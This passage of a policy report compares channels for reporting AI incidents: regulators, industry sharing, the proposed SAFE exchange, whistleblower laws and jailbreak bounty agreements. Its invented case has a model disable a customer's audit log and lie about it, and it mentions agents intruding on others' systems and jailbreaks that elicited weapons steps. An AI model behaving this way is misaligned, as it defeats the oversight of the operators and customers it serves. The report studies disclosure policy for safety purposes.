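| Recipient | What it can do with a report | Whom it may tell | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Demand evidence, and restrict or withdraw models | Other authorities, where the law allows | The EU's AI Office, with the Commission |
| Government body without enforcement powers | Test models and advise | Often the rest of the government | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
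| Industry group | Help members find and fix the same fault | Its members | The Frontier Model Forum |
| Neutral custodian | Look for patterns and issue warnings | Anyone, without names | NASA, in aviation |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and issues no orders. But it is part of the Commerce Department, so a developer that reported an incident to it would have to trust that the report would not reach the department's export control officials.

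A law could stop regulators from using a company's report against it. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 generally bars American agencies from taking regulatory action against a company based on information obtained only from its report. Such a rule would be harder to honour for AI, because a power company that reports a cyberattack is usually the victim, whereas a developer may be reporting that its own product is dangerous. Officials who knew of the danger would look for other grounds to act, and would often be right to do so.

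In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, advises governments to start by collecting only security incidents. McGregor argues that governments have shared data on software flaws for decades, while records of harm meet more political resistance because they expose powerful companies to lawsuits. A bill introduced in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the kinds of AI incident and set out a path to federal reporting that starts with voluntary measures. Starting with security incidents would cover agents that break into other companies but might miss a model that lies to its own operators.

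### What the leading developers tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 agreement already lets six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) share information about weaknesses in models, people trying to steal or tamper with them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for nine listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or preparing for incidents.

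The developer in the invented case could use this channel, because a tendency to switch off logs is a weakness that makes a model less safe. The other five companies could then test their own models for it. But the agreement is voluntary, and none of the nine purposes is to warn a customer or a regulator.

The agreement limits what a member can do with information it receives from other members. It would not have kept the Fable bypass from the White House, because Amazon had found the bypass itself.

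The Forum says the first year of sharing brought concrete improvements in safety and security, but its brief gives no figures. It also warns against letting participation trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less. They probably would, but without any duty to report, six competitors could all know about a dangerous fault while no authority did. A law could avoid part of this problem by basing the duty on the incident itself, so that telling the Forum would neither create the duty nor fulfil it. But a member that learned of a fault through the Forum and then found it in its own models would have to report it, so members might prefer not to ask about faults.

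### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition Nvidia had launched eight days earlier, published a draft for a wider channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

Members would have to report an AI system that got into someone else's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no authorisation. They would also report certain near misses. A company could not excuse itself by saying that it had mistaken a real target for a simulated one. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive give these deadlines:

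| Deadline | What the member must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary account, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

OpenAI would have missed the first of these by weeks in the Medicare case. The disabled audit log fits the list less well. The model had permission to be on the customer's servers and leaked nothing, so the developer could argue that the model had only misused its access.

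The draft also has members keep prompts, tool calls, permissions, credentials and a full timeline, which is most of what an investigator would want and far more than SB 53 requires. Nvidia executive Justin Boitano compared these records to an aircraft's flight recorder and told Axios that SAFE was modeled on NASA's reporting system.

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) promises independent governance in which no single vendor controls the findings. It does not name a body to hold the reports, a role NASA fills for aviation. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

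The draft also gives members no legal protection. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", so a court could order a member to hand over the detailed records it had preserved for SAFE. McGregor thinks fear of such orders explains why companies have shared so few incidents over the past eight years. The 2022 law on critical infrastructure would help only partly, because it keeps the report and documents written solely to prepare it out of court, but still lets a victim's lawyers ask for the original logs. They probably should be able to, since those logs may be the only proof of what the model did.

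Nvidia's deputy security chief, Julien Soriano, told Axios that there had been very little pushback. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which are among the companies with the most to report, had not joined the Alliance when the draft came out.

The Open Secure AI Alliance moved under the Linux Foundation on 2 September, according to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026), which still described SAFE as a proposal. The Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists SAFE as a current request for comments.

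### Employees who report without permission

A developer decides whether to use any of these channels, but its staff can report an incident to the authorities on their own. If they are likely to do so, staying silent is riskier for the developer. The laws that protect staff who report cover less than an engineer might assume.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from telling the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

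SB 53's whistleblower protections probably do not cover the engineer who found the disabled log. Reading a product's records may not count as managing catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not make the incident reportable. California's general whistleblower law might protect her better if she thought her employer was deceiving its customer, because it covers employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of any law.

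The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They may report directly to an authority, which normally has three months to tell them what it has done. They may go public if the authority does not act in time or the danger is imminent. The AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. However, the directive protects people who report lawbreaking, and lawyers still disagree about which incidents the AI Act covers.

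In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress. The bill would protect people who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the company had broken no law. No employment contract could waive the protection. Unless the bill passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

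### Outside researchers and secrecy agreements

Outside researchers often have trouble finding anyone to tell about AI faults. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting them, run by developers, security bodies and operators of public databases. Only three accept anonymous reports, while nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations.

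Confidential channels are worse for jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting them. Both pay for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must first apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids disclosing even fixed jailbreaks without the company's consent. It is also unclear whether a researcher may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

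Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given steps for building a chemical weapon. The only response was an automatic reply.

Developers also grade the findings themselves, mostly by rules that researchers can't see. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. Even with those contacts, he has found that developers dispute the severity of findings and set their own timetable for repairs. He and Barton-Cooper would benefit from better terms for testers, but the wording of the agreements supports their complaint.

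A secrecy agreement weakens the developer's incentive to report faults, an effect that a bounty programme's public image hides. In the earlier example with penalties waived, reporting was better for the developer only because an outside tester might go public. If that tester had signed a lasting secrecy agreement and kept to it, silence would have been better for the developer. The developer would have learned of the fault and made it less likely that anyone else would.

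Some secrecy is necessary, because anyone can copy a published jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping the prompts and harmful outputs secret but letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the fault or a set period has passed. Researchers could tell governments and other affected developers immediately. Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 is close to this proposal. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without a secrecy agreement, tell other developers and publish at a time agreed with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's treatment of hacking and weapons jailbreaks to pressure after the June suspension, since weapons jailbreaks are hardly less dangerous.

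In the longer run, Longpre and colleagues want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. Longpre's team has built an early-stage tool that can send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases, but developers are free to ignore the reports.

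### One incident by three routes

Suppose the engineer finds the disabled log on day 0 and the developer files a report on day 3. The regulator in this example warns other developers after a month and publishes only yearly totals. The custodian requires immediate notice to victims, sends an anonymous warning on day 14 and publishes the full report, with the company's name, on day 180.

| Who learns | Public report | Confidential report to a regulator | Report to a neutral custodian |
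|---|---|---|---|
| The customer whose log was disabled | Day 3, with everyone else | When the regulator or developer decides | Day 3, directly |
| The regulator | Day 3 | Day 3, with the logs if it asks | Day 14, without the name |
| Other developers | Day 3 | Day 30, without the name | Day 14, without the name |
| Customers of the four sibling models | Day 3 | Only if the regulator restricts those models | Day 180 |
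| The public | Day 3 | In a yearly total | Day 14 in outline, day 180 in full |

The regulator can act soonest under the first two arrangements. Under the third, the sibling models might run for six months before anyone with authority over them knew they were suspect. The developer may have replaced the whole family by then, in which case publication would do the developer much less harm.

The developer's expected loss depends heavily on the custodian's rule on notifying victims. A customer who learns on day 3 that a model lied about its audit log can call the regulator on day 4. If telling the customer raises the chance of discovery by other routes from 20% to 50%, reporting to the custodian costs the developer about 1.9 billion dollars. That is roughly as much as a confidential report to the regulator, so the custodian loses most of its appeal. A developer that hides the incident from everybody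 still expects to lose only 0.92 billion.

### When confidentiality becomes concealment

The main objection to confidential channels is that officials and competitors may know about a danger while the people exposed to it don't. In CircleID, Accascina asks whether secrecy is supposed to be safe for the company, its users or the researchers trying to understand the fault. He warns that embarrassment to a company can quietly start to count as a risk to the public. Officials can also worry about embarrassment, as they did in the Medicare case.

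The security argument for secrecy is also much weaker for the disabled log than for a jailbreak. Publishing the basic facts would not give anyone a new method of attack, so secrecy would mostly protect the developer's sales.

Companies can use confidentiality to hide incidents without going through an outside channel. McGregor advises them to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's legal liability. Engineers would still learn from the failure, which is better than having no record of it. But a customer harmed by the model might never find the evidence needed to claim compensation.

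Immediate notice to victims is the most important remedy, even if it reduces the number of reports, because the customer with the disabled log may have to check months of unrecorded activity. But a rule about notifying "affected" parties may leave out customers of sibling models in the same family, who have not been harmed yet and could still avoid it. A custodian could require the developer to warn them as well if tests had not cleared the sibling models within, say, 30 days.

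Publication after a fixed delay would inform everyone else, but the date has to be hard to move. SAFE's 30-day account is due only "when appropriate", and Cybersecurity Dive reports that legal and investigative constraints could also hold it back. Those constraints would apply to almost any serious incident. Accascina would keep individual reports confidential but publish the lessons by default, with exceptions that are narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company could correct errors and point out real dangers, but it would not make the final decision on publication.

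Aggregate statistics reveal less. A customer cannot learn from a yearly total whether its own servers are at risk. The figures that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would be more useful, because they would show how often people found jailbreaks in each model, how serious these were and how long the developer took to fix them. Readers could see which developers had left reports unaddressed for months, and attackers would learn nothing about how to break the model. But naming the models would also expose developers to some of the bad press that they use confidential channels to avoid.
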